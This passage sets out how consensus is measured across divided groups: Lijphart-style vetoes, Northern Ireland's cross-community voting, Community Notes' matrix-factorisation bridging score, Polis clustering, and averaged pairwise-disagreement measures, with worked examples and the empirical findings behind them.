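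The convener can show this by putting the existing arrangement to a vote as a separate statement. If that also fails, the honest report is that the groups share no position on the issue. Someone may then have to decide by majority rule or another method, but the decision would not express shared values. This answers the objection when the consultation only reports values, but not when a government or company has promised to act only on statements that pass, because then a small group can prevent change.

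### The case for sharing power

The political scientist Arend Lijphart defended vetoes that do have such force in *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977). He argued that deeply divided countries need to share power among their main groups. In his model, leaders of all these groups govern together, each group can veto decisions on matters vital to it, public posts and money go to the groups in proportion to their size, and each group runs its own affairs as far as possible.

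Lijphart accepted that a veto could let a minority tyrannise the majority, but expected groups to use it sparingly. Every group has a veto, so a group that blocks too much invites the others to do the same. Having a veto also makes a group feel secure, so it has less need to block, and leaders can see that constant blocking would bring government to a halt.

The idea that a veto brings security fits the peacebuilders' dialogues well. Konya and colleagues thought that participants would join only if they could see that the other side couldn't turn the results to its advantage. A score that no side could raise without the others offered some assurance of that, even if one side had more participants. But the study had no comparison group that used overall approval, so it can't show how much the choice of measure contributed to participants' willingness to join.

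Lijphart's argument about restraint is harder to apply. In van Elteren and Kleshnina's model, a member that would gain from blocking a proposal lets it pass only if it would lose at least as much in future cooperation by vetoing it. Participants in a single anonymous consultation have no future cooperation to lose. But they also have less to restrain, because a person who declines to approve a value she does not hold is answering the question honestly, while a party leader who blocks a budget may be trying to get something in return.

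Critics of power-sharing doubt that leaders restrain themselves even in government. Donald Horowitz argued in *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985) that politicians who depend on votes from their own group have little reason to compromise with other groups. He preferred electoral rules that make candidates seek support from more than one group. Other critics object that giving groups formal powers entrenches the divisions between them and leaves people who belong to no recognised group with less influence.

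Members of Northern Ireland's Assembly register as unionist, nationalist or other. Under the Northern Ireland Act 1998, a vote that requires cross-community support can pass under either of two rules. The first requires a majority of all members voting, a majority of the unionists and a majority of the nationalists. The second requires 60% of all members voting and at least 40% of each of those two groups. If the groups in the example were unionists and nationalists, A would fail under both rules, B would pass under both, and C would pass only under the second.

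The 60% and 40% thresholds weaken each group's veto, because a bare majority of its members can no longer block a measure. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) instead scales a minority's blocking power to its size. But a weaker veto still preserves the status quo when one group is united. In 2015 the Democratic Unionist Party used the cross-community procedure to stop a motion for same-sex marriage that a narrow majority of the Assembly supported.

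Members who register as "other" count towards the overall total but not towards either group's threshold, so their votes matter less in these decisions. Similarly, if the convener of a consultation reports the lower of the two approval rates for Israelis and Palestinians, or for Democrats and Republicans, participants who identify with neither side get no separate protection. The peacebuilders' dialogues dealt with this by recognising a third group, but each group added this way can also block agreement.

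## How does Community Notes score agreement across viewpoints?

Remesh and Polis can protect only the groups that a convener has named or that software has found. Community Notes instead places each rater on a scale of viewpoints. It estimates how much of a note's support the raters' positions explain, then scores the note on the support that remains.

### From a supermajority to bridging

Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, a pilot on Twitter (now X). According to Baxter, Coleman and colleagues in *The Making of Community Notes*, it opened with 500 volunteers and treated a note as valid if 84% of its ratings were "helpful". Under this supermajority rule, a note could pass even if most people on the smaller side rejected it.

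The team wanted notes that people across the political spectrum would find helpful. It also published its code and data, which would have made a plain count of votes easy to game. It tried several kinds of algorithm, including variants of PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by their links. It chose one based on agreement between raters who have disagreed in the past. Community Notes then launched more widely in the United States in October 2022 and worldwide in December.

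The name "bridging-based ranking" comes from a 2022 white paper by Aviv Ovadya, a technology researcher outside Twitter. He proposed it as an alternative to ranking posts by the engagement they attract, and gave Birdwatch as an example. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), the paper in which Twitter's researchers introduced their algorithm, quotes his definition of it as a ranking that rewards behaviour that "leads to positive interactions across diverse audiences, even when the topic may be divisive". In 2023 Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, who later worked on the study of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, extended the idea to recommender systems and governance.

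Ovadya's definition is about how people treat one another, while the Birdwatch algorithm measures only whether they rate the same note as helpful. Ratings are far easier to measure, but a high score does not show that a note improved relations between the two sides.

### What goes into a predicted rating

A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The model predicts each rating by adding four parts:

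predicted rating = global average + rater leniency + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The global average reflects how readily raters choose "helpful". Rater leniency adjusts the prediction for a person who is more generous or stricter than most. The rater factor marks where a person stands on the main line of disagreement, and the note factor shows which end of that line the note appeals to. The product of these two factors raises the predicted rating if their signs match and lowers it if they differ. The note intercept is the support that the other parts don't explain, and it is the note's score.

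Suppose the global average is 0.2, a rater's leniency is 0.1, the note intercept is 0.3 and the note factor is 0.5. For a rater with a factor of 0.8, the predicted rating is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 1. For an equally lenient rater with a factor of −0.8, it is 0.2.

Community Notes uses matrix factorisation, which searches for the numbers that best reproduce the ratings. It works from the ratings alone, with no labels for who is on the left or the right. Recommender systems use the same technique to predict which films a person will like, so they need the match between person and film. Community Notes sets aside the equivalent match between rater and note, and scores each note by the one number that is the same for every rater.

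The search minimises the sum of the squared errors and two penalties:

(actual rating − predicted rating)²
+ 0.15 × (global average² + rater leniency² + note intercept²)
+ 0.03 × (rater factor² + note factor²)

The penalties keep the software from assigning large numbers based on little evidence. After 45 weeks, the median Birdwatch note had only four ratings, so Wojcik and colleagues left out notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who had given fewer than ten. They also penalized a large intercept five times as heavily as an equally large factor, so that the software would attribute support to viewpoint wherever it could. They preferred missing some good notes to displaying bad ones.

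### A line through the ratings

For a single note, the model fits a straight line through a graph of the note's ratings. Each point represents one rating. Its horizontal position is the rater factor, and its vertical position is the rating minus the global average and the rater's leniency. The slope of the line is the note factor, and its height at the middle of the horizontal scale, where the rater factor is zero, is the note intercept.

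A note that only one side likes produces a steep line, while one that both sides like produces a high, flat line. The intercept is an estimate of how a rater in the middle would respond to the note, even if no such rater has seen it.

The penalties also affect the intercept. Suppose everyone who has rated a note stands at +1, and their ratings come to 1 after the subtractions. Any line with a height of 1 at that point fits perfectly. A flat line has an intercept of 1 and a penalty of 0.15, while a line with an intercept of zero has a slope of 1 and a penalty of 0.03. The perfect fit with the smallest penalty, 0.025, has an intercept of one-sixth and a slope of five-sixths. Unanimous support from one side therefore gives the note an intercept of only about 0.17.

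This protection weakens as the raters get closer to the middle. If they were all at +0.5, the same calculation would give an intercept of about 0.44. That position is realistic, because Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) treat −0.5 to +0.5 as covering most of the range of rater factors on X in *Gaming Consensus*. Actual intercepts would be lower, because the global average and leniency usually account for part of each rating first.

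In 2022, a note was given the status "helpful" if its intercept was at least 0.40, "not helpful" if it was −0.08 or below, and "needs more ratings" if it was in between. In 2026, Selvam and colleagues still give 0.40 as the usual threshold for display. The intercept measures support beyond what the rest of the model predicts, so 0.40 does not mean 40% approval.

### Two groups on the line

A simplified version of the model lets us compare this score with the group measures. In this version, the group of 70 sits at +1 and the group of 30 at −1, there are no penalties, and the global average and everyone's leniency are zero. The best-fitting line then passes through each group's approval rate, and its height at 0, midway between the groups, is the plain average of the two rates.

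| Statement | Approval at +1 | Approval at −1 | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 10% | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 0 |
| C | 43% | 100% | **0.71** | −0.29 |

The intercepts match the overall approval rates with the two groups weighted equally, so C again comes first. Since the score is an average, strong support on one side can make up for weak support on the other. A statement that everyone on one side approves and everyone on the other rejects would score 0.50, ahead of a statement that 45% of each side approves. Minimum group approval and the product would both put the second statement far ahead, since its minimum is 45% and the first statement's is zero.

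These figures are only illustrative and are not comparable with the live threshold of 0.40. All three statements would pass it, even the one that a whole side rejects. On X, the penalties shrink the intercept, the global average and leniency account for some of the support, and raters are spread along the scale instead of grouped at its two ends.

In the simplified version, though, "not helpful" ratings can raise a note's score. The note with unanimous support at +1 and no other ratings had an intercept of about 0.17. If an equal number of raters at −1 then called it unhelpful, the line would run from 1 at +1 down to 0 at −1, and the intercept would rise to nearly 0.5. Selvam and colleagues prove that this problem can sometimes occur in the full model too.

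X's published rules therefore limit the slope. A note can't become "helpful" if its note factor is 0.5 or more in either direction, even if its intercept is high enough. X also delays some provisionally helpful notes to collect more ratings. The slope limit keeps out notes whose support leans heavily to one side, but it doesn't set a minimum approval rate for each side, which a convener could do on Remesh.

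### One line of disagreement

Each rater factor is a single number, so the model can represent only one division between people. Wojcik and colleagues tried giving each rater and note a second number. This reduced the typical error on ratings withheld from training only from 0.076 to 0.073, and it made the model harder to interpret and reproduce. They kept one dimension but expected to add more as the number of contributors grew.

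The first 45 weeks of Birdwatch produced about 160,000 ratings. By January 2025, the public data contained 126.9 million. X still used one dimension to represent viewpoints in 2026, for what Selvam and colleagues call practical reasons. More recent versions of the code fit some topics separately, so a person's estimated viewpoint can differ from one topic to another.

A single line can miss a division that matters. Suppose a country has two parties of equal size, and in each party 80% of people speak the majority language and 20% a minority language. If 90% of majority-language speakers and 10% of minority-language speakers approve a note, its approval rate is 74% in both parties. If the model's scale captures only party, the simplified intercept is 0.74, higher than for A, B or C, although nine in ten minority-language speakers did not approve the note.

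The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, raised this problem when Meta asked for advice on using a similar system outside the United States. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, it urged extreme caution in countries where a single line cannot describe the divisions that drive violence. The model might also miss the most important division. A technical expert told the Board that in a country with a prominent liberal-conservative divide, raters might split mainly over a football star. The software would then treat agreement between his fans and his critics as bridging.

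Adding dimensions is not an easy remedy, because each one requires more information about every rater. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, gave each rater 200 numbers to find people with similar views. Their model closely reproduced the existing ratings. But they had removed the penalties and were not trying to predict new ratings, so the close fit does not show that 200 dimensions would score notes better.

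### What the surveys and the platform data found

Twitter's researchers tested the model on people who did not take part in Birdwatch. In December 2021, they surveyed 7,387 Twitter users about 38 notes that at least one of eight candidate algorithms had ranked highly. Some respondents saw a potentially misleading post alone and others saw it with a note. Respondents who saw a note chosen by matrix factorisation were 41% less likely to agree with the post than those who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the figure was 22%, the same as for the tested notes in general. Compared with the baselines, Democrats found the bridging notes about 3 percentage points more helpful and Republicans about 10 points more.

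The researchers used this survey to choose an algorithm, so chance may have inflated the chosen algorithm's result. In April 2022 they surveyed another 15,935 people about 46 new notes, and the reduction in agreement was 26%. The new notes had to meet a lower threshold than the one for public display, which may also partly explain why the reduction was smaller than in the first survey.

In the second survey, the notes' effect on belief did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, but opinions of the notes did. Nearly 80% of Democrats found them helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. At least 70% of each party's supporters found them helpful or were neutral. Even though the algorithm had selected the notes for broad support, a convener could not have used these results to claim majority approval on every side.

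Notes also make people less likely to spread a post. In an early experiment on Twitter, users who saw notes on posts were 25–34% less likely to like or repost them. That experiment measured individual decisions, but each person who doesn't repost something also keeps it from others who would have seen it through them. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, tried to measure the whole effect. They followed 40,074 posts from 2023 with proposed notes, and compared the 6,753 that received a note with weighted combinations of posts that had previously spread in the same way.

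| Measure | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 45.7% | 11.4% |
| Likes | 43.5% | 13.0% |
| Replies | 22.9% | 7.3% |
| Views | 14.0% | 5.7% |

The two columns differ because notes appear late. Slaughter and colleagues' figures imply that when a note appeared, the post already had about three-quarters of the reposts it would ever have received.

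These results support displaying notes, but they provide little evidence about bridging in particular. They compare posts that had a visible note with posts that had none, so they don't test whether notes chosen by another rule would have worked less well. Only the December 2021 survey compared rules directly, and it covered 38 notes.

### Accurate notes that stay hidden

Most notes never reach the public. In the January 2025 data that Selvam and colleagues analysed, 7.9% of 1.85 million notes had the status "helpful", 4.0% were "not helpful" and 88.1% were "needs more ratings". The last label is misleading because it covers both notes with few ratings and notes with many ratings whose intercept falls between the two thresholds. More ratings might not settle the status of the second kind, because the raters may disagree.

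Columbia Journalism Review reports that this can leave divisive misinformation without correction. The Oversight Board cites a study of misleading posts on X for which contributors had proposed accurate notes. In 74% of cases, users never saw those notes, though the figure depends on the researchers' judgement of which notes were accurate.

Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of the 43,782 displayed notes in their data later lost their "helpful" status and disappeared. This happened more often to notes on posts about politics or health, and to notes on posts by influential users. Notes received a surge of new ratings after they were displayed. People whose rating history resembled the note writer's became more favourable, while those with opposing histories became more negative. On the line, this split makes the slope steeper and can pull the middle below the threshold.

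Simulations by Chuai and colleagues suggest that negative ratings from opponents contributed substantially to these disappearances. The researchers treat this as a vulnerability, and it may often be one, especially when raters organise. But some of the notes may have reached the threshold only because few opponents had seen them, in which case the later ratings corrected a mistake. The ratings alone can't show which explanation is right for a given note.

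The team at X has responded to the complaint about hidden notes. Baxter points out that many proposed notes are inaccurate or badly written, so the low rate of display partly reflects quality control. He also says that people who disagree about most things can still agree on concrete facts, such as that a video of a bombing is two years old. Coleman, who leads the project, adds that most of the notes people see do concern divisive political topics. He thinks a correct note that one side considers unfair may inform nobody and may damage trust in the whole system.

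The argument about trust is plausible, but the team's own survey weakens the claim that such notes inform nobody. The notes in the December 2021 test reduced agreement with misleading posts by 22% on average, although the bridging model would not have chosen all of them. This suggests that a note can inform readers without winning approval across viewpoints, but it does not show how well an accurate but divisive note would do, because all the notes had ranked highly on some measure.

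The problem is more serious when the score is used to check facts than when it is used to identify shared values. A false claim about a vaccine is still false when raters split along party lines, so hiding the correction does harm. But if participants in a consultation split the same way over a statement of values, the statement is not a shared value, and it is correct to leave it off the list.

### Which raters to trust

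The original algorithm fits the model twice. After the first round, it compares each rater's early ratings with the provisional result and removes raters who matched it less than 66% of the time. This filter and a similar one for people who had written poor notes removed roughly half of the raters in the 2022 data. In September 2022 the platform added Rating Impact, a score that rises when a person's rating matches a note's final status and falls when it does not. New contributors need a high enough score before they can write notes.

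A filter like this can remove careless or malicious raters. It can also lead people to predict the outcome instead of giving their own opinion. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this by re-estimating rater factors before and after October 2022. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained were closer to the middle on average. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between viewpoint and rating fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial subjects also received fewer notes than other subjects after the change.

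This fits the idea that minority raters began to conform, but it's hard to be sure because notes also went public across the United States in October 2022, which brought in new raters and new kinds of posts. Alimohammadi and colleagues addressed part of this problem by comparing established raters with newcomers, and found a larger shift among the established ones. That still doesn't separate the effect of Rating Impact from everything else those raters experienced at the time.

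They propose to judge raters by consistency instead. They first fit a model with the same four parts and record how far each rating is from its prediction, then give more weight to raters whose errors vary less. If one person's ratings typically miss the prediction by 0.1 and another's by 0.4, the variances are 0.01 and 0.16, so the first person's ratings count 16 times as much. Someone who always disagrees with the majority can keep full influence if the disagreement follows a stable pattern.

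On past data, this method predicted new ratings better than X's algorithm. But raters who are easier to predict don't necessarily have better judgement. The model already accounts for viewpoint, so a person who always votes with their side is easy to predict. A person who weighs each note separately, and sometimes sides with opponents, is harder to predict, so their ratings could count for less. That would work against the system's aim of rewarding agreement across a divide. The proposal removes the penalty for being in the minority, but someone would still need to test whether the notes it selects are more accurate or more widely acceptable.

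### The systems in use

X still publishes its code and data, and the matrix factorisation described here remains the core of its system. X has added components to counter coordinated rating and a model meant to predict which notes will lose their status. It has also tested an alternative scoring method, the Gaussian Model, on a random group of users, hoping to display many more notes.

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end professional fact-checking in the United States and introduce notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It built its system on X's open-source algorithm. According to its *Community Notes* page, a contributor's ratings count only after the first ten. Meta told the Oversight Board that it could not say exactly how many helpful ratings a note needs, or how much its raters must have disagreed in the past. The Board received some performance figures in confidence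 but did not have data like X's, so its advice relied mostly on research about X. It recommended that Meta keep notes out of countries in crisis or protracted conflict and countries with a history of large disinformation networks.

TikTok and Google have similar systems, but Selvam and colleagues know of no publicly disclosed bridging algorithms for fact-checking besides X's and Meta's. Outsiders therefore can't check how TikTok or Google decides that people with different views agree.

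## What happens when the groups are drawn differently?

A group measure can rank statements differently when the convener divides people into different groups, even if nobody changes a vote. Suppose the convener divides the 100 people in the example into two age groups of 50 instead of the groups of 70 and 30, and each statement is equally popular with younger and older participants.

| Statement | Minimum, groups of 70 and 30 | Minimum, age groups | Product, groups of 70 and 30 | Product, age groups |
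|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | **68%** | 0.09 | **0.46** |
| B | **60%** | 60% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| C | 43% | 60% | **0.43** | 0.36 |

Statement A goes from last place to first on both measures. The same would happen with any grouping unrelated to the votes, because each group would then approve at about the overall rate. A grouping can also give a score of zero to any statement that isn't unanimously approved. If one group consists of the 40 people who did not approve B, then B's minimum and product are both zero. A convener who reports approval in every group therefore has to defend the choice of groups.

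### Groups named in advance

If groups are named in advance, the convener can announce them before voting starts, participants know which one they belong to, and anyone can check the result. This approach also suits claims about particular groups. Konya and colleagues, for example, wanted to know what Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could both accept, so those were the groups to measure.

The weakness is that the convener must already know which division matters. Otherwise a minority spread across both parties can go unnoticed, like the minority-language speakers in the earlier example. A named group's approval rate can also hide a division among its members. *Graphical model-based clustering of categorical data* (2026) groups members of Congress by their votes on 16 issues and finds two main groups of Republicans, who differ mostly over missile and anti-satellite programs. If two equally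 large wings of a party approved a statement at 95% and 25%, the party's rate would be 60%, and the statement would look as acceptable to that party as B is to each group in the example.

The convener could count each wing separately, but only after learning that the wings exist.

### How Polis finds groups

Polis looks for the divisions in the votes. It does this in three steps, each of which involves a choice that affects the result.

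Polis first fills each empty cell of the vote matrix with the average vote on that statement, because the later steps need a number in every cell. If 60 people agree, 20 disagree and 20 pass, the average is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4, so everyone who has not voted on the statement gets 0.4. In a dataset with 15.5% of the possible votes, the other 84.5% of the cells contain these averages. Polis uses the averages only to form the groups and calculates each group's approval rate from real votes.

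Grossi (2026) says in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that this method may be considered crude. His other objection, that the software attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them, applies to the more sophisticated predictions on Remesh.

In the second step, Polis maps the participants. With only two statements, each person's votes would give a position on a flat chart, with one statement on each axis. A conversation with 128 statements has 128 axes, so Polis uses principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce them to two. PCA finds the flat surface closest to everyone's points, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to them. The map's first axis is the direction in which participants differ most, and the second is the direction at right angles to it in which they differ most.

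People who vote alike on many statements are placed close together on this map. A disagreement that affects only one or two statements may barely show up, even if it matters a lot to some participants. Grossi adds that PCA was not designed for yes/no votes. He also questions whether minimising a total distance is the right goal in a democratic process, and suggests looking for a map that loses little information while guaranteeing fair representation.

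The third step, k-means clustering, divides the map into a chosen number of groups, k. It starts with k centres and assigns each person to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its group and reassigns everyone, repeating this until nobody changes group.

K-means produces groups even where there is no gap between people. Suppose six people stand at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a line. With k = 2, the method separates the first three from the last three. The person at 2 is then grouped with the person at 0, two steps away, but not with the person at 3, one step away. Grossi points out that some people may end up far from the centre of their group, and that researchers have developed fairer clustering methods. The Computational Democracy Project accepts that k-means can find only limited kinds of patterns, but values it for being predictable and easy to interpret.

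Polis chooses the number of groups, k, using the silhouette coefficient, which is higher when people are close to their own group and far from the nearest other group. Polis considers only two to five groups, so it never produces a single group. Gelauff had a reported number of groups for 114 conversations, of which 85 had two groups.

### Regrouping the same votes

Gelauff tested how much the reported number depends on the way Polis updates its groups during a conversation. For 112 of the conversations in his study, he recalculated the groups from scratch using the final votes, keeping the same range of two to five groups.

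| Number of groups | Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | Recalculated from the final votes (112 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 |

The two methods gave the same number of groups in 70 of the 112 conversations, though they may have put different people in each group. The fresh calculation gave more groups in 33 conversations and fewer in 9. Gelauff does not claim that its numbers are more accurate.

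An extra group can change which statement wins. Suppose a new calculation splits the group of 70 into two groups of 35. Of B's 42 approvers in the old group, 32 are in one new group and 10 in the other. Of C's 30 approvers in the old group, 15 are in each. B's minimum falls from 60% to 29%, and its product falls from 0.36 to 0.16. C's minimum stays at 43%, and its product falls from 0.43 to 0.18. C is now ahead on both measures, and B no longer has a majority in every group.

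The groups Polis publishes depend on the order of events as well as the final votes. Polis updates its map as votes arrive, and each update starts from the axes, group centres and number of groups from the previous one. This helps keep the map steady while people are voting.

K-means can produce different groups depending on where its centres start. Suppose four people stand at the corners of a rectangle 4 units wide and 3 units high. If the two centres start on the left and right, the method pairs the people on each side and stops. If the centres start at the top and bottom, it pairs the people along the top and those along the bottom, then stops. People in the left and right pairs are closer to each other, but the method doesn't switch from the top and bottom pairs because each person is already nearest to their own pair's centre.

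Polis exports the final votes and groups, but not the earlier states or the times of the updates, so an analyst can't retrace the steps from the exported file. Gelauff could not meaningfully recover the reported groups. Random chance does not seem to be the main obstacle, since the groups came out identical in 97.8% of cases when he varied the random starting point of the first PCA round across 180 conversations. An analyst also has to know which exported votes to ignore, because Polis sets rejected statements to zero before forming the groups but keeps their votes in the file.

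Blair and colleagues measured how regrouping participants changed the scores in one Polis conversation with 371 statements. They reproduced Polis's scores almost exactly when they used the groups Polis had assigned. When they formed new groups with a method designed to be as close to Polis's as possible, the ranking of statements stayed similar, but roughly one pair of statements in nine changed order, and one statement's score moved by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1. A convener could still use such a ranking to find promising statements, but should be wary of relying on any one statement's score.

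Gelauff recommends that conveners do their own analysis after a conversation closes. This would let others reproduce the result, but it would also let a convener try several groupings and publish the one that favours a preferred statement, unless the convener announced the method before voting began.

### Averaging over every split

Blair and colleagues propose a measure that needs no clustering. Every statement already divides the participants into people who approve it and people who do not. To score statement X, they take another statement, Y, and check how well X does among the people who approve Y and among those who do not. They repeat this for every other statement and average the results.

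They prove that any score meeting three conditions must be an average of this kind. Two are hard to object to. The score must stay the same if participants swap identities, or if the convener copies every participant the same number of times. The third, additivity, requires that when the same people respond to two batches of statements, the score for both batches together equals the average of the two separate scores, weighted by the number of statements in each batch. This condition is easier to challenge because it gives every statement equal weight, even if it repeats another.

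The convener must still choose how to score each split. One option is to take the lower of the two approval rates, which is the p-mean at its strictest setting. The other is pairwise disagreement, their measure that ignores how the non-approvers are divided. For a single split it is:

4 × (share of all participants who approve both X and Y) × (share of all participants who approve X but not Y)

They illustrate the method with six voters and two statements. Voters 1, 2, 3 and 4 approve X, and voters 1 and 5 approve Y. Of Y's two approvers, only voter 1 approves X, and of the other four voters, 2, 3 and 4 do. The pairwise disagreement score of X is therefore 4 × 1/6 × 3/6 = 1/3. For Y's score, the voters are grouped by whether they approve X. Of X's four approvers, only voter 1 approves Y, and of the other two voters, only voter 5 does, so the score is 4 × 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/9.

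| Statement scored | Approval on each side of the split | Minimum | Product | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, split by Y | 1 of 2 and 3 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Y, split by X | 1 of 4 and 1 of 2 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The name comes from another way of calculating the same ranking, which counts how often each pair of people who approve a statement voted differently on the other statements. Among X's approvers, there are three disagreements, because voter 1 disagrees about Y with voters 2, 3 and 4. Y has only one pair of approvers, voters 1 and 5, and they disagree about X. The ratio of three to one matches the scores of 1/3 and 1/9. A statement therefore ranks high if many people approve it and those people often disagree about other statements.

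This measure gives small minorities little weight. When everyone approves X, a statement Y that divides people equally contributes a score of 1, while one that divides them 90 to 10 contributes 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. A group of ten people who reject X can therefore lower its score only slightly. Because the score depends on how evenly the other statements divide people, even unanimous approval does not guarantee a score near 1, and a convener should not compare scores between consultations.

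Averaging the lower approval rate from each split avoids this dependence on group size, but it can still hide a rejection. If the lower rate is 70% on nine splits and zero on a tenth, the average is 63%. Neither version can show that every side accepts a statement.

### The French elections

Blair and colleagues compared their two measures with the Polis score using approval votes from the French presidential elections of 2002 and 2007. The data covered 2,597 voters and 16 candidates in 2002, and 2,836 voters and 12 candidates in 2007, with no votes missing. They used their own version of the Polis method to find the groups.

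| Election | Candidate | Overall approval | Rank by pairwise disagreement | Rank by averaged minimum | Rank by Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Bayrou | 47% | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 2007 | Royal | 41% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2002 | Chevènement | 30% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2002 | Jospin | 40% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2002 | Bayrou | 33% | 3 | 3 | 2 |

In 2007, both new measures ranked François Bayrou, a centrist, first, while the Polis score ranked him 11th out of 12. Blair and colleagues attribute the difference to the particular groups that the clustering produced. The candidate ranked first by the Polis score had lower approval than Bayrou and supporters who disagreed less with one another.

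They treat Bayrou's lead on both approval and disagreement among supporters as evidence for the new measures. But pairwise disagreement ranks such a candidate first by construction, because its score is proportional to the square of a candidate's approval rate times the average disagreement among their supporters. The 11th place is still hard to defend, because a bridging measure should rank highly a centrist approved by nearly half the voters.

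Overall approval would also have ranked Bayrou first among the published top five candidates, so this case doesn't show that finding him required a new bridging measure. In 2002 the Polis score ranked him second, and the new measures ranked different candidates first. In three smaller sets of votes, with 60 to 82 voters each, the three measures mostly agreed.

### When most votes are missing

A useful measure must also work with incomplete votes. Blair and colleagues deleted votes from the French data and compared each new ranking with the one based on complete data. They scored the similarity of the two rankings from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order), with 0 meaning no relation, and averaged the scores from 20 trials for each share of votes kept.

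Randomly deleting votes made the Polis ranking noticeably less reliable once fewer than half remained, while both new measures stayed close to their original rankings. In a simulation of how Polis chooses which statements to show, the Polis ranking at low voting rates correlated negatively with its own full-data ranking in both elections. The median voting rate in real Polis datasets is 15.5%, well within the range where the ranking became unreliable.

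Blair and colleagues suggest that the single clustering step causes the problem. Their version of Polis also excludes people with fewer than seven votes, which may be another cause. With 12 candidates and 15.5% of votes kept at random, voters have fewer than two votes left on average, and only about two of the 2,836 voters would be expected to have seven or more. In a conversation with 128 statements, the same rate would leave about 20 votes per person on average. The French test may therefore exaggerate how unreliable Polis is in practice.

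Averaging over splits has its own difficulty with missing votes, because the convener can measure X's approval among Y's approvers only from people who voted on both. If each person votes on a random 15.5% of statements, only about 2.4% will have voted on any given pair, or about eight people in a conversation of 332. Averaging many such small samples reduces the noise, but the minimum still tends to come out too low when votes are few.

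Blair and colleagues prove that the number of participants needed for a good estimate rises only slowly with the number of statements. The proof assumes that a person's chance of voting on a statement does not depend on who they are. Its result is far too cautious to use for planning. For 128 statements with 15.5% of votes observed, it guarantees an error below 0.1 with 95% probability only if there are nearly two billion participants. Blair and colleagues accept that such worst-case numbers may be unrealistic and rely on the French tests to show that the method works in practice.

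They also applied the measures to a real Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, with 339 voters, 54 statements and 15.7% of possible votes. Each measure chose a different winner:

| Measure | Highest-ranked statement, in brief | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise disagreement | Income inequality needs action, and this is a good if imperfect start | 72% |
| Averaged minimum | Businesses should not pay less than a livable wage | 63% |
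| Polis score | Customers will have to pay more, and some may spend less | 59% |

The complete votes are unknown, so this comparison can't show which measure came closest to the ranking full participation would have produced. But the choice of measure does affect what a convener would report. A city could have presented the shared view as support for the policy, a principle about wages, or a worry about prices.

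### What the average leaves out

Averaging removes the need to choose groups but makes the result depend on which statements people submit. Suppose a consultation has five statements that split people over taxes and five that split them over religion. Statement S scores 0.8 on each tax split and 0.2 on each religious split, for an average of 0.5. Statement T scores 0.6 on all ten, so it ranks higher. If participants then submit 15 more statements that split people over taxes in the same way, S rises to 0.68 and overtakes T, although nobody has changed their mind.

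Blair and colleagues expect contentious issues to attract more statements, which would justify giving those issues more weight, and they expect moderators to remove off-topic statements. These expectations seem reasonable for some consultations, but the number of statements may also reflect how persistent a few participants are. The researchers suggest having human moderators or a language model weight statements by how substantial they are. Someone would then have to decide which disagreements matter, much as a convener does when naming groups. Returning to the Polis method would not avoid the problem, because PCA also gives more influence to disputes that appear in many statements.

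The average also can't distinguish two opposing camps from a population with many scattered views. Imagine two populations of 16 people, each voting on the same four statements. In the first, eight people approve all four and the other eight approve none. In the second, every possible combination of votes appears once. Each statement splits both populations eight to eight, so a fifth statement that everyone approves scores 1 on all four splits in both. The scores are the same even though only the first population has opposing camps for the fifth statement to unite.

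Blair and colleagues suggest measuring disagreement between two people by Euclidean distance, to give more credit for bridging hostile camps. For yes/no votes, however, this is the square root of the number of disagreements, which gives less credit. The average distance between people would be 1 in the population with two camps and about 1.34 in the scattered one. Squaring the number of disagreements would work better, giving averages of 8 and 5 respectively.

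A convener could instead measure polarisation and diversity separately. Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections*, sort voters into like-minded groups and compare agreement within those groups with agreement overall. When overall agreement is low, the population is polarised if agreement is high within two groups, and diverse if it stays low within the groups. In their tests, an election with two opposing camps scored 1 on all three of their polarisation indices, while one with random votes scored between 0.05 and 0.18.

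These indices describe the whole population, so a convener can't use them to identify which statement bridges a divide, but could use them to check whether there are two camps to bridge. To calculate them, though, the convener has to go back to sorting people into groups.

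## How can voters manipulate each measure?

The calculations so far have treated each vote as a real person's honest opinion. Suppose someone adds ten false participants to the example of 100 people. All ten approve statement A, and the convener counts them in the smaller group. A's approval rises from 68 out of 100 to 78 out of 110 overall, and from 3 out of 30 to 13 out of 40 in the smaller group. The table also shows what happens if the ten join the larger group, or if they join the smaller group and reject B.

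| Measure | A, real votes | A, ten false approvers in smaller group | A, ten false approvers in larger group | B, real votes | B, ten false rejecters in smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall approval | 68% | 71% | 71% | 60% | 55% |
| Minimum group approval | 10% | 33% | 10% | 60% | 45% |
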